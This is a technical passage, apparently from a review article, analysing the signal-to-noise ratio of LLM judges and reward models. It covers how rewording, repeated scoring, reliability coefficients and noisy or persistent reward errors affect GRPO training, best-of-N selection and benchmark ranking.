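Some persistent errors depend on how a response is written. Zheng and colleagues looked for these by rewriting travel plans without changing their content. They adapted five travel requests for two, three, five and eight travellers, and prepared a high-, a medium- and a low-quality plan for every combination. They then rewrote each of these 60 plans 55 times, with five versions of each of 11 kinds of change.

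Some changes affected only whitespace or headings. Others paraphrased the text, changed the order in which the plan discussed the travellers, or moved the passages about travellers whose needs the plan served badly. Simple programs made some of the changes, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the rest, working from a structured record of each plan's facts so that it would not add or omit any. Three judges then scored each rewrite once and each original five times, at temperature zero.

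The table gives the variances for plans for eight travellers, leaving out the low-quality plans, whose scores had little room to vary.

| Judge | Plan quality | Exact repeats | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Medium | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | High | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Medium | 0.00 | 1.67 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | High | 0.00 | 1.46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Medium | 1.31 | 1.32 |
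| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | High | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| All three, pooled | Medium and high | 0.42 | 1.10 |

In the pooled results, rewrites produced 2.64 times as much variance as exact repeats. But the judges scored each rewrite only once, so the rewrite variance also includes the random error found in exact repeats. Subtracting the repeat variance (0.42) from the rewrite variance (1.10) leaves 0.68 due to rewriting, about 1.6 times the repeat variance. For DeepSeek's scores of medium-quality plans, the same subtraction leaves almost nothing. Gemini's repeat variance was zero, which strongly affects the pooled ratio. A simple average over the other two judges gives a ratio of about 1.5.

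The pooled variances imply that the ratio falls from about 2.7 for two travellers to 1.6 for three, then rises to 2.1 for five and 2.6 for eight. Both kinds of variance roughly doubled between two travellers and eight, so the judges became noisier overall without becoming proportionally more sensitive to wording. The individual entries in the table are imprecise because each repeat variance comes from five plans scored five times each. If the errors are normal, the true value could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate.

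Changes to the way a plan discussed its travellers had the largest effects. With eight travellers, the variance across all judges and quality levels was 0.34 for exact repeats, 0.52 when only whitespace and bullet styles changed, and 0.93 when the plan's explanations of trade-offs were reversed between cause-to-effect and effect-to-cause order. In one case with three travellers, DeepSeek's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3 across five orderings of the same sections, although some of that range was probably random error.

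Zheng and colleagues assume that a person would give every rewrite of a plan the same score. If the intended standard rewards clear presentation, some of the variance they count as noise is signal. The effect on training also depends on how much the policy varies its presentation. If all the responses in a group discuss the travellers in the same order, much of the error caused by that order may be the same for each response and cancel out.

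The experiment measures noise but not signal. Zheng and colleagues report no measured SNR, and the ratios in their table of sign probabilities are hypothetical inputs to the formula. Measuring an SNR would require the variance of true reward among plans that a policy actually wrote for the same request. If that variance were 1, using the pooled repeat variance as the noise would give an SNR of 2.4, and the judge would order 82% of pairs correctly under the normal model. Using the rewrite variance would give an SNR of 0.9, and the judge would order 74% correctly.

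Comparing noise alone can't show which scoring method separates responses best. When Gemini judged medium- and high-quality plans for eight travellers, rewriting produced a variance of 1.57 with an overall score, 0.82 with scores on five fixed dimensions, and 2.22 with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Scoring fixed dimensions was the most stable method, but it may also have compressed the real differences between plans.

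An evaluator can include errors caused by wording in the variance split by scoring each response twice, once as written and once reworded. The difference between the two scores then reflects both random error and sensitivity to wording. It does not reflect any bias that affects both versions, such as a preference for expensive hotels.

### Coefficients calculated across questions

A reported reliability coefficient gives the signal-to-noise ratio for ranking responses to the same prompt only if its signal comes from differences between those responses.

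In the study described earlier, two judges repeatedly scored two strong answers to each of 29 questions. Yagubyan found intraclass correlations of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, which correspond to SNRs of 1.4 and 3.4. With only one answer per question, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.77 for one set of answers, and 0.53 and 0.78 for the other. All the stable variation in these single-answer results is between questions. Since including both answers hardly changed the correlations, the combined coefficient contains almost no information about how well a judge distinguishes two answers to the same question.

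Yagubyan also divides the total variance of the scores into 55.3% between questions and 44.7% within them, treating the between-question share as real differences in quality and the within-question share as noise.

What Yagubyan calls noise may include some of the within-question differences that GRPO relies on. The judges' intraclass correlations imply that noise makes up 42% of the variance for one judge and 23% for the other, but the within-question share is higher than both. This could be because it also includes stable differences between the two answers or between the two judges.

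The published figures allow a rough estimate of the SNR within a question. The within-question variance is 0.36, and the average score gaps given earlier were 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 points for GPT-4.1-mini. A gap of d gives a signal variance of d²/4, so the SNRs are about 0.03 and 0.09. If the judge scored each answer once, the scores would put two answers in the same order as its long-run averages only 59% and 66% of the time, respectively. These estimates are too crude to use as measurements of the judges, because they treat all the within-question variance as noise, use the same noise variance for both judges and replace the full range of gaps with an average. However, they are far below the 1.4 and 3.4 that the intraclass correlations suggest.

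The judges were more consistent when they compared the two answers side by side. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. Under Thurstone's model, a pair with that rate of disagreement is about 1.6 noise standard deviations apart, while the average score gaps are about 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations.

Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose exaggerates weak or non-existent differences in quality. The statistical test of the scores doesn't establish this, because it checks whether one model's answers scored higher overall across the 29 questions, so large differences in opposite directions on individual questions could cancel. Side-by-side comparison might also be more precise, since the judge can apply the same interpretation of the question to both answers. Checking whether the more consistent verdicts are also more accurate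 would require a trusted standard.

Exact repeats revealed only some of the instability, as in the experiment of Zheng and colleagues. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the rate of disagreement from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But when Yagubyan replaced the grading instructions with an equivalent version, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from 20 comparisons, so some nearly tied cases may have changed by chance.

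### Coefficients that depend on the test material

KR-20, the coefficient of agreement among checklist items, can mislead even when an evaluator calculates it for a single prompt. Disagreement among the items lowers KR-20 even if the judge marks every item correctly.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Louis Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each answer included some of the ten statements on its question's checklist and omitted others, so the correct verdict for every statement was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each statement was present. In the 180 answers for which its output was usable, it misjudged 4.72% of the statements, nearly always by accepting one that was missing.

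Zhu then simulated a judge with this error rate and varied only the answers. Each answer had its own probability of containing any given item. KR-20 averaged 0.007 when that probability was 50% for every answer, and 0.679 when it ranged from 10% to 90% across answers. The coefficient can also be nearly the same for judges with different error rates. It was 0.451 for a judge with a 10% error rate and 0.457 for one with a 20% error rate, because the second judge marked a more varied set of answers.

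A judge can score accurately and still have a KR-20 near zero. When every answer has a 50% chance of containing each item, the answers differ by chance in how many items they contain. The simulated judge makes few mistakes in counting them, and its totals correlate with the correct totals at about 0.91. KR-20 is low because the presence of one item doesn't help predict the presence of another.

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show the same discrepancy. The correct totals had a variance of about 4.7 and the judge's errors had a variance of about 0.7, which gives an SNR of 6.5, whereas treating its KR-20 of 0.52 as a reliability would give 1.1. The correlation of 0.92 between the judge's totals and the correct ones implies an SNR of 5.6, which differs from 6.5 because the judge's errors depended on how many items were missing. Both the 6.5 and the 5.6 pool the questions, and spotting known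 sentences is much easier than judging an essay, so neither is a guide to judges in general.

Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on the correct verdicts as well as on the judge's. If an error-free judge would get a similar value, the coefficient mainly describes the answers and the checklist. The same check shows that the dependability index, a statistic for tests with a pass mark, is easy to misread. On Zhu's correct verdicts, the index ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 depending on the pass mark. Read as the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions, those values would mean that an error-free judge was wrong in 32% to 46% of cases.

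### Item response models

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, try to separate the judge's behaviour from the quality of what it scores. They use item response theory, a branch of test theory that models the probability of each answer from a person's ability and the properties of the question. They apply it to seven models that rated texts or images, replacing the person's ability with the quality of the rated sample.

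They gave each judge four versions of the same grading prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. The probability that a sample receives a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ (theta) is the quality of the sample, and βₖ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or more. The discrimination α determines how steeply that probability rises with quality near βₖ. Each of the four versions of the prompt has its own α and β values, but a sample's θ is the same in all of them.

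The model produces an estimate of θ for each sample, together with the uncertainty in that estimate. Choi and colleagues use these to calculate

marginal reliability = variance of the estimates / (variance of the estimates + average uncertainty)

with the uncertainty also expressed as a variance. They accept values above 0.7, a common convention in psychology that corresponds to an SNR of 2.3. A low value, in their interpretation, suggests that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

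Zhu objects that this coefficient, like other reliabilities, also depends on how much the samples vary in quality. The objection is sound, and it also applies to the item response model. To fix its scale, the model assumes that quality has a standard deviation of about 1 in whatever set of samples it analyses. When the samples vary less in quality, one unit of θ therefore represents a smaller real difference, and the same judge gets a lower α.

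A reliability below 0.7 is still a useful warning if the samples resemble those the judge will score in practice. Comparing several judges on the same samples also avoids the problem, at least partly, because the spread in quality is the same for every judge. But the coefficient can't detect errors common to all four prompts, because the model treats them as part of θ. Choi and colleagues check for these errors separately by comparing the judges with human raters.

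The 0.7 threshold is also less demanding than it appears. The coefficient measures the reliability of an estimate that combines ratings from all four versions of the prompt, whereas a training system usually uses one score per response. If the four ratings are equally informative and their errors are independent, a combined reliability of 0.7 corresponds to only 0.37 for each rating, or an SNR of about 0.6. Even this figure can partly reflect differences between prompts, because θ places every sample in the data set on one scale.

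## Does the ratio predict how well training and selection turn out?

A judge with an SNR of 1 gives the wrong advantage sign to about a quarter of responses, yet a policy can still learn from its scores. Each update averages over many responses, and a training run makes hundreds or thousands of updates, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Judge errors matter more when a system picks the best of several responses, because it chooses once, from one set of scores.

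### Why wrong signs can cancel

In the blue-sky group, response B has a true gap of +0.5. If σ is 1, its advantage (before any division by the standard deviation) is negative 28% of the time. But the wrong-signed advantages are smaller in magnitude, averaging −0.54, while the right-signed ones average +0.91. Weighted by how often each occurs, they average +0.5, the true gap.

The same holds for the whole update. For each response, the algorithm computes a gradient gⱼ, the direction that makes that response more likely, and multiplies it by the response's advantage. The judge's errors therefore add this term to the average over the group:

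(ζ₁g₁ + ζ₂g₂ + … + ζ_G g_G) / G

where ζⱼ is the group-centred noise. If the judge's error averages zero for every response, whatever the response contains, then each ζⱼ averages zero and so does the whole term. The expected update is the same as with an error-free judge.

The errors still make individual updates less precise. When the average update is small compared with the scatter from one response to the next, the variance of an update is roughly proportional to the variance of the scores, which judge error raises from τ² to τ² + σ². Matching the precision of an error-free judge then takes about 1/ρ times as many responses, or twice as many at an SNR of 1 and five times as many at an SNR of 0.25. In this simple case, the SNR determines how much data the policy needs but not what it eventually learns.

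A bias toward long answers doesn't cancel in this way, because the judge's error on those answers averages above zero. The bias pushes every update toward length, and collecting more responses only makes that push more consistent. Clipping also disrupts the cancellation, because it limits updates differently for positive and negative advantages.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

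With an error-free judge, the scores in a large group have a standard deviation of τ. With a noisy judge, it is √(τ² + σ²). After GRPO divides by it, a true gap of Δ* contributes

Δ* / √(τ² + σ²) = √ρ · (Δ* / τ)

The signal in the advantages therefore shrinks to √ρ of its error-free size, which is 0.71 at an SNR of 1 and 0.45 at an SNR of 0.25. The advantages overall keep the same typical size, and noise makes up the rest.

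A higher learning rate could compensate for the division if every prompt had the same SNR, but not when the SNR varies between prompts. Suppose the noise variance is 1 for every prompt, and the signal variance is 1 for half the prompts and 0 for the other half, whose responses are all equally good. Before the division, the advantages have a variance of 2 on the informative prompts and 1 on the uninformative ones. The division reduces the variance on the informative prompts to 1 and leaves the other unchanged, so it shrinks only the advantages that contain signal. Reaching a given precision then takes a third more responses than without the division. The advantages from the uninformative prompts still average zero, so they slow training but don't bias it.

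### Experiments with random errors

Several research groups have tested this by adding errors to rewards on purpose. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Qwen3 8B learned to solve short Python problems, and unit tests scored its programs. In some runs, the training system reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share p of the groups. Reversing a whole group turns each advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is

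(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A

The average advantage has the right sign whenever p is below one-half. At p = 0.3, it is 40% of its original size, and 30% of the signs are wrong, which is more than a judge with an SNR of 1 gets wrong on average. Without noise, the policy's average score on new problems late in training was 0.890. The score fell by less than one percentage point at noise rates up to 20%, by 1.4 points at 25% and by only 2.0 points at 30%, but it dropped substantially at 40% and above.

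The true loss could be larger than these averages. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the evaluation used only 90 problems. The system also left the penalty for failing to put the program in a code block unchanged, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting. Most importantly, the system drew new reversals each time a problem came up, so an update that went the wrong way in one pass through the 374 training problems could go the right way in the next.

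Reversing the rewards of individual responses did more damage than reversing those of whole groups, even though both have the same effect on a response's expected reward. GRPO's divisor depends on all the scores in the group, so two kinds of noise that give the same average rewards can give different average advantages. Kim's reversals of single advantages also did damage.

Other models and training set-ups gave very different results. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, although the average update should still have been in the right direction. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, independent reversals lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7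 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, so a policy that learned more slowly also finished with a lower score. They also used no clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about six points.

A policy can improve even when the reward contains no signal, so improvement after training doesn't prove that the judge's scores had a high SNR. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on a newer test, AIME 2025, and Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Clipping may reinforce habits the model already had, such as reasoning in code. The model may also have seen the test during its original training, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with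 only 3.8% for a Llama model.

### Experiments with errors that stay the same

Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that random reversals are a poor model of real mistakes. Most verifiers for mathematics are fixed programs that compare a response with an answer key. If the key is wrong, the same error recurs every time the problem comes up.

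Earlier work reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answer keys came within 5% of one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang checked those keys and found that 16.4% were correct. After removing the correct ones, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on other mathematics tests. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong keys did less damage, and the average loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong.

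Youden's index explains why a wrong key is worse than a random verdict. Every correct response fails, so the false-fail rate is 1. If a share m of the wrong responses match the key, the false-pass rate is m, and

J = 1 − m − 1 = −m

The index is negative on that problem, so the expected update favours one particular mistake. The wrong answer keys were mistakes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had made itself, so it was likely to repeat them and be rewarded.

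Random keys did even more harm. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as answers, the trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than it had before training, possibly because hardly any response matches a random number, and dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare chance match a very large advantage. A single match in their groups of 16 would have an advantage of about 3.9.

The problem also occurs with ordinary human mistakes. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a data set for translating questions into database queries and found that 62% needed correction. Five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

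Some persistent errors are harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examine Python problems whose unit tests accept some wrong programs. They report that false passes raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The policy did not learn to produce more of the wrong programs that passed. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the damage depended on how often the policy's early responses contained the trigger for a false pass and how much advantage the trigger gave. The models did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Egashira and colleagues conclude that neither the overall error rate nor Youden's index reliably predicts the outcome.

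Training with very inaccurate judges does seem to give worse results. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, training made the policy worse when the judge was at most 81% accurate and improved it when the judge was at least 92% accurate. *An Imperfect Verifier* also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached a score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. The experiment had one run per judge, and the judges differed in both the number and the kind of errors, so it can't show which difference mattered.

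### When the scores hardly differ

A policy can learn slowly even from a judge that never puts two responses in the wrong order. If the judge gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write to a prompt, the gradient is close to zero. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the variance of these scores the reward variance. It proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. Cutting the average variance to an eighth therefore doubles the lower bound on that time.

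The proof assumes the algorithm can compute the gradient exactly, so collecting more responses would not remove this limit. The policy improves slowly because the differences in reward are small, even without noise.

To test this, Razin and colleagues used a high-quality reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for people's true preferences and trained Pythia-2.8B with six other reward models. Five were ordinary reward models that ordered 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's responses correctly. The sixth kept ArmoRM's exact order, so its accuracy was perfect, but it compressed the differences between responses. Its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and it raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models.

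The table shows how well each property predicted the gains after one pass through the training data.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in the model's own reward | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful, because they come from only six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues expect accurate models to be harder to exploit. In longer training with the ordinary reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall.

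Reward variance includes noise as well as signal. In the simple model from the first section, it equals τ² + σ², so a judge that assigned widely scattered random scores would have high reward variance and no signal. For example, RM-Gemma-2B, a publicly available reward model in the study, had the highest reward variance for every policy tested and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

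The main experiments used RLOO without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would undo a uniform compression of the scores within a group. Training with a noise-free judge would then be equally fast whether its scores were compressed or widely spread, but if the scores contained noise, the division would amplify it along with the signal.

### Ties, accuracy and training results

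Coarse scores can completely hide differences between responses, because tied responses have equal advantages. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, using questions in medicine and science. Each question had a list of criteria, and the judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. The reward was the weighted total. They trained two small policies using GRPO with groups of eight responses and two judges. A stronger model graded the results on four test sets.

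Ratings reduced the share of tied responses in all eight training settings. They also gave higher average test scores in 10 of the 16 comparisons, but this is weak evidence, because 16 coin flips produce at least 10 heads 23% of the time. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings gave higher average scores in seven of eight comparisons.

GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were nevertheless less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings where Zhang and colleagues compared both with the majority verdict of three stronger models. This comparison measures accuracy on individual criteria, whereas training depends on differences between total rewards. A rating can be on the wrong side of the pass mark for one criterion and still help separate a good response from a mediocre one. Across both judges, the ratings were more consistent than the verdicts over five repeated calls in seven of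 eight settings. Fewer ties and less transient error would both raise the SNR of the rewards, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure that SNR.

Accuracy and training results moved together in another comparison. When the judge assessed all the criteria in one call instead of a separate call for each, accuracy and consistency fell in seven of eight settings, and more groups had identical rewards throughout. Policies trained with the single-call judge did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

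But ties can't explain every result. Asking the judge for its verdict first and its explanation second produced the best average in 12 of 16 cases, compared with three each for explaining first and for giving no explanation, even though none of the three methods consistently reduced ties.

### Choosing the best response

The SNR predicts the results of selection more directly than those of training. Under the normal model, selecting by a judge's scores achieves a fraction √ρ of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random choice, whatever the group size. This fraction is also the correlation between scores and true rewards for responses to one prompt.

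In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) called this share the recovery and measured it on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg treated reference scores supplied with the data as the true rewards.

Across all responses, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. If that correlation applied within each prompt, the normal model would predict a recovery of 47%. The actual recovery was 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

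Most of the agreement between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores came from differences between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27, which predicts a recovery of 27%, much closer to the actual result. Agreement within prompts therefore contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. The within-prompt correlation corresponds to an SNR of about 0.08, whereas the overall correlation would suggest 0.29.

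These low values partly reflect the task. Two of the four responses came from the same model with the same instructions, so the differences in quality may have been small. Any random errors in the reference scores would also lower the measured correlation, so GPT-5 may agree with the true rewards more closely than these values suggest.

Coarse scoring was another obstacle. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16.1%. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare responses side by side on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Many of the earlier ties had concealed differences GPT-5 could detect. In 3,662 pairs, it had given equal scores although the reference scores differed. When it compared those responses directly, it nearly always chose one, with an accuracy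 of 78.5%.

The 61.2% recovery is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad response. Choosing between two responses is also easier than choosing among four. Side-by-side comparison did not always help in stricter tests with four responses and a limited number of judge calls.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of candidate responses per question. With four candidates, the response their judges selected scored 7.8 points higher on average than a single response from the same policy. With 40, the gain was 17.2 points, 2.2 times as large. The normal model predicts a factor of 2.1. There was no sign that rare, very inflated scores made selection worse as the number of candidates grew. But another language model measured the gains, so any bias it shared with the judges would look like an improvement.

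### Ranking models by benchmark

Developers also have to rank whole models. Before an expensive training run, they often train small models on several candidate data sets and choose the data set whose model scores best on a benchmark. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested how often the small models' order matched that of larger models trained on the same data. They used 25 data sets and compared models of 60 million to 750 million parameters with models of one billion. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of data sets whose models score in the same order at both sizes.

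Their signal-to-noise ratio is

[(highest score − lowest score) / mean score] / [standard deviation of the last checkpoints / their mean score]

The numerator compares the final scores of different models. The denominator uses checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at intervals during training. The model's benchmark score fluctuates between checkpoints, and Heineman and colleagues treat this fluctuation as noise.

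Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy, which correlated only weakly with the signal alone or the noise alone. We would expect this from Thurstone's law, because the chance of ordering two items correctly depends on the gap between them relative to the noise. A benchmark can be unreliable despite widely spread scores if they fluctuate a lot, and is little use despite very stable scores if all the models score the same.

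The ratio divides a range by a standard deviation, so it is not directly comparable with the SNR used for judges. For 25 normally distributed scores, the range is about 3.9 standard deviations on average. A ratio of 10 therefore corresponds to a variance ratio of about 6.5, or 5.5 after subtracting the noise in the final scores themselves. Heineman and colleagues compared about 20 measures of spread and chose the one that gave the highest correlation, so the correlation of 0.791 may be slightly too high, though many of the other measures gave similar results.

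The study supports using a ratio to predict rankings, but it doesn't test whether a reward's SNR predicts the results of training a policy on that reward. The noise it measures comes from fluctuations during training, whereas a judge's noise comes from scoring mistakes. Decision accuracy compares a benchmark's ranking of small models with its ranking of larger ones, so a benchmark that consistently ranked worse models above better ones could still have a high ratio and high decision accuracy.

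## How can the ratio be raised, and at what cost?

The simplest way to raise a judge's SNR is to score each response several times and average the scores. If all the error is transient, averaging k scores divides the noise variance by k and multiplies the SNR by k. In terms of reliability, this is the Spearman–Brown formula:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published the Spearman-Brown formula in 1910. Testers use it to predict how much more reliable an exam becomes when they add questions of the same kind. By the same formula, averaging four scores from a judge with an SNR of 0.5 raises the reliability from 0.33 to 0.67. Getting 90% of signs right on average takes an SNR of about 9.5, so this judge would need to score each response 19 times.

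### Where repeated scoring stops helping

The formula is too optimistic when some of the error is persistent. Suppose the signal variance is 1, and a judge's noise variance of 2 consists of 0.25 persistent error and 1.75 transient error. Averaging k scores reduces only the second part:

SNR = 1 / (0.25 + 1.75/k)

The table assumes that both kinds of error are normal and unrelated to true reward.

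| Scores per response | SNR | Right sign, averaged | SNR if all the error were transient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 0.78 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.13 | 0.81 | 4 |
| 16 | 2.78 | 0.83 | 8 |
| No limit | 4.00 | 0.85 | No limit |

Three extra scores raise the average accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, but adding more can never raise it above 0.85. Re-scoring would not reveal this limit, because as more scores were averaged, their repeat reliability would approach 1 while the share of their variance that reflects true reward would level off at 0.8.

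Zheng and colleagues describe such a ceiling for travel plans that have to suit several people. Averaging many calls removes random variation in how much weight the judge gives each traveller, but the average still reflects the judge's usual weights, which may not be the ones the developer wants.

Averaging repeated calls does not reduce the noise if the judge always gives the same score to the same input, as Gemini-3-Flash did at temperature zero. The developer has to change something between calls, such as the wording of the response, the grading instructions or the judge model. Averaging then reduces the errors that depend on whatever was changed. For example, Gemini's scores for medium-quality plans for eight travellers had a variance of 1.67 across rewrites, so averaging over four independently chosen rewrites would cut this part of the noise variance to about 0.42. The developer has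 to pay for the rewriting as well as the extra calls, and any bias that affects all the versions remains.

### How to spend 16 judge calls

With a fixed number of judge calls, scoring each response more times leaves fewer responses. The table assumes a judge with an SNR of 0.5 per call and only transient error, and a budget of 16 calls per prompt. Its third column compares each advantage's sign with the policy's expected reward, using the formula derived earlier for groups of different sizes.

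| Split | SNR of the averaged scores | Right sign against the policy's average | Variance of the average update (first row = 1) | True gap of the top-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 responses, scored once | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 1.02τ |
| 8 responses, scored twice | 1 | 0.73 | 1.4 | 1.01τ |
| 4 responses, scored 4 times | 2 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.84τ |
| 2 responses, scored 8 times | 4 | 0.72 | 6.3 | 0.50τ |

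Sign accuracy peaks at four responses with four scores each. With more responses, each score contains too much error. With only two, the scores are accurate but the group mean is a poor estimate of the policy's average.

However, this counts only signs, and the policy learns from the average over all the responses. Sixteen responses with 69% of their signs right can provide more information than four with 75%. By the approximation in the previous section, the variance of the average update is roughly proportional to

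(τ² + σ²/k) / (G − 1)

after rescaling each split to the same expected update. (This ignores clipping and division by the standard deviation.) By this measure, scoring 16 responses once is the best use of the calls. Four responses scored four times give an update with 2.5 times the variance, so the policy would need 2.5 times as many prompts for the same precision.

The cost of writing the responses can reverse this conclusion. Let c be the cost of generating one response, measured in judge calls. At a fixed group size, reaching a given precision takes a number of responses proportional to τ² + σ²/k, and each costs c + k. Multiplying the two and finding the minimum gives the best number of scores:

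k = √(c / SNR)

where the SNR is that of a single score. If a response costs as much as eight judge calls and the SNR is 0.5, the best number is four. A second score is worthwhile once c exceeds twice the SNR, which for this judge means once a response costs more than one judge call. Long reasoning traces with a cheap judge therefore favour repeated scoring, and short answers with an expensive judge favour more responses.

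Scoring 16 responses once each and scoring eight twice each are almost equally good ways to pick the best response, but the second requires generating half as many responses.

### Removing a source of error

A developer who knows where a judge's error comes from may be able to remove it instead of averaging it out. Zheng and colleagues try this for the travel plans. They model a judge that gives one overall score as estimating two things at once, how satisfied each traveller would be and how much each traveller should count:

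R̂ = Σᵢ (wᵢ + ηᵢ)(uᵢ + δᵢ) + ε

Here uᵢ is the true satisfaction of traveller i and wᵢ is the intended weight. The judge's errors in the two are δᵢ and ηᵢ, and ε is whatever error remains. The weights always add up to 1, so a judge that gives one traveller more weight must give the others less. If all the travellers are equally satisfied, such shifts don't affect the score. If the errors in the weights all have the same variance σ_η² and the same correlation with one another, the noise they cause has variance

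n² / (n − 1) × σ_η² × (variance of satisfaction across the n travellers)

In one example, five travellers have satisfaction scores of 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6. For one version of the plan, the judge gave more weight than usual to the two unhappy travellers and less to the other three. This lowered the overall score from about 4.4 to 3.7, although the plan's content was the same.

The DECOMPR method fixes the weights before the judge sees any response, which sets every ηᵢ to zero. A program calculates the weights from the travellers' requests, giving more weight to those with strict requirements, many preferences or needs that conflict with other travellers'. The judge then assesses each traveller's satisfaction separately.

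Fixing the weights makes them consistent but not necessarily correct. In a made-up example, a plan gives three travellers satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. The plan scores 0.72 with equal weights and 0.55 with DECOMPR's weights, which give the first traveller two-thirds of the total weight. If the developer intended equal weights, the method has made a transient error persistent.

The measured noise reduction depended on the number of travellers. The table gives the variance of Gemini's scores across rewrites of medium- and high-quality plans.

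| Scoring method | 2 travellers | 8 travellers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Separate satisfaction scores, judge chooses the weights | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Separate satisfaction scores, DECOMPR's weights | 0.64 | 0.75 |

With eight travellers, about three-quarters of the improvement came from scoring them separately and the rest from fixing the weights. With two travellers, the overall score was the most stable. These figures measure only noise, so they don't show how much the SNR rose.

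They also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on 6,000 travel requests, using each scoring method as the reward, and tested the resulting models on 650 new tasks.

| Reward | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| DECOMPR | 7.07 | 49.82 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Fixed quality dimensions | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| Before this training | 6.17 | 48.11 |

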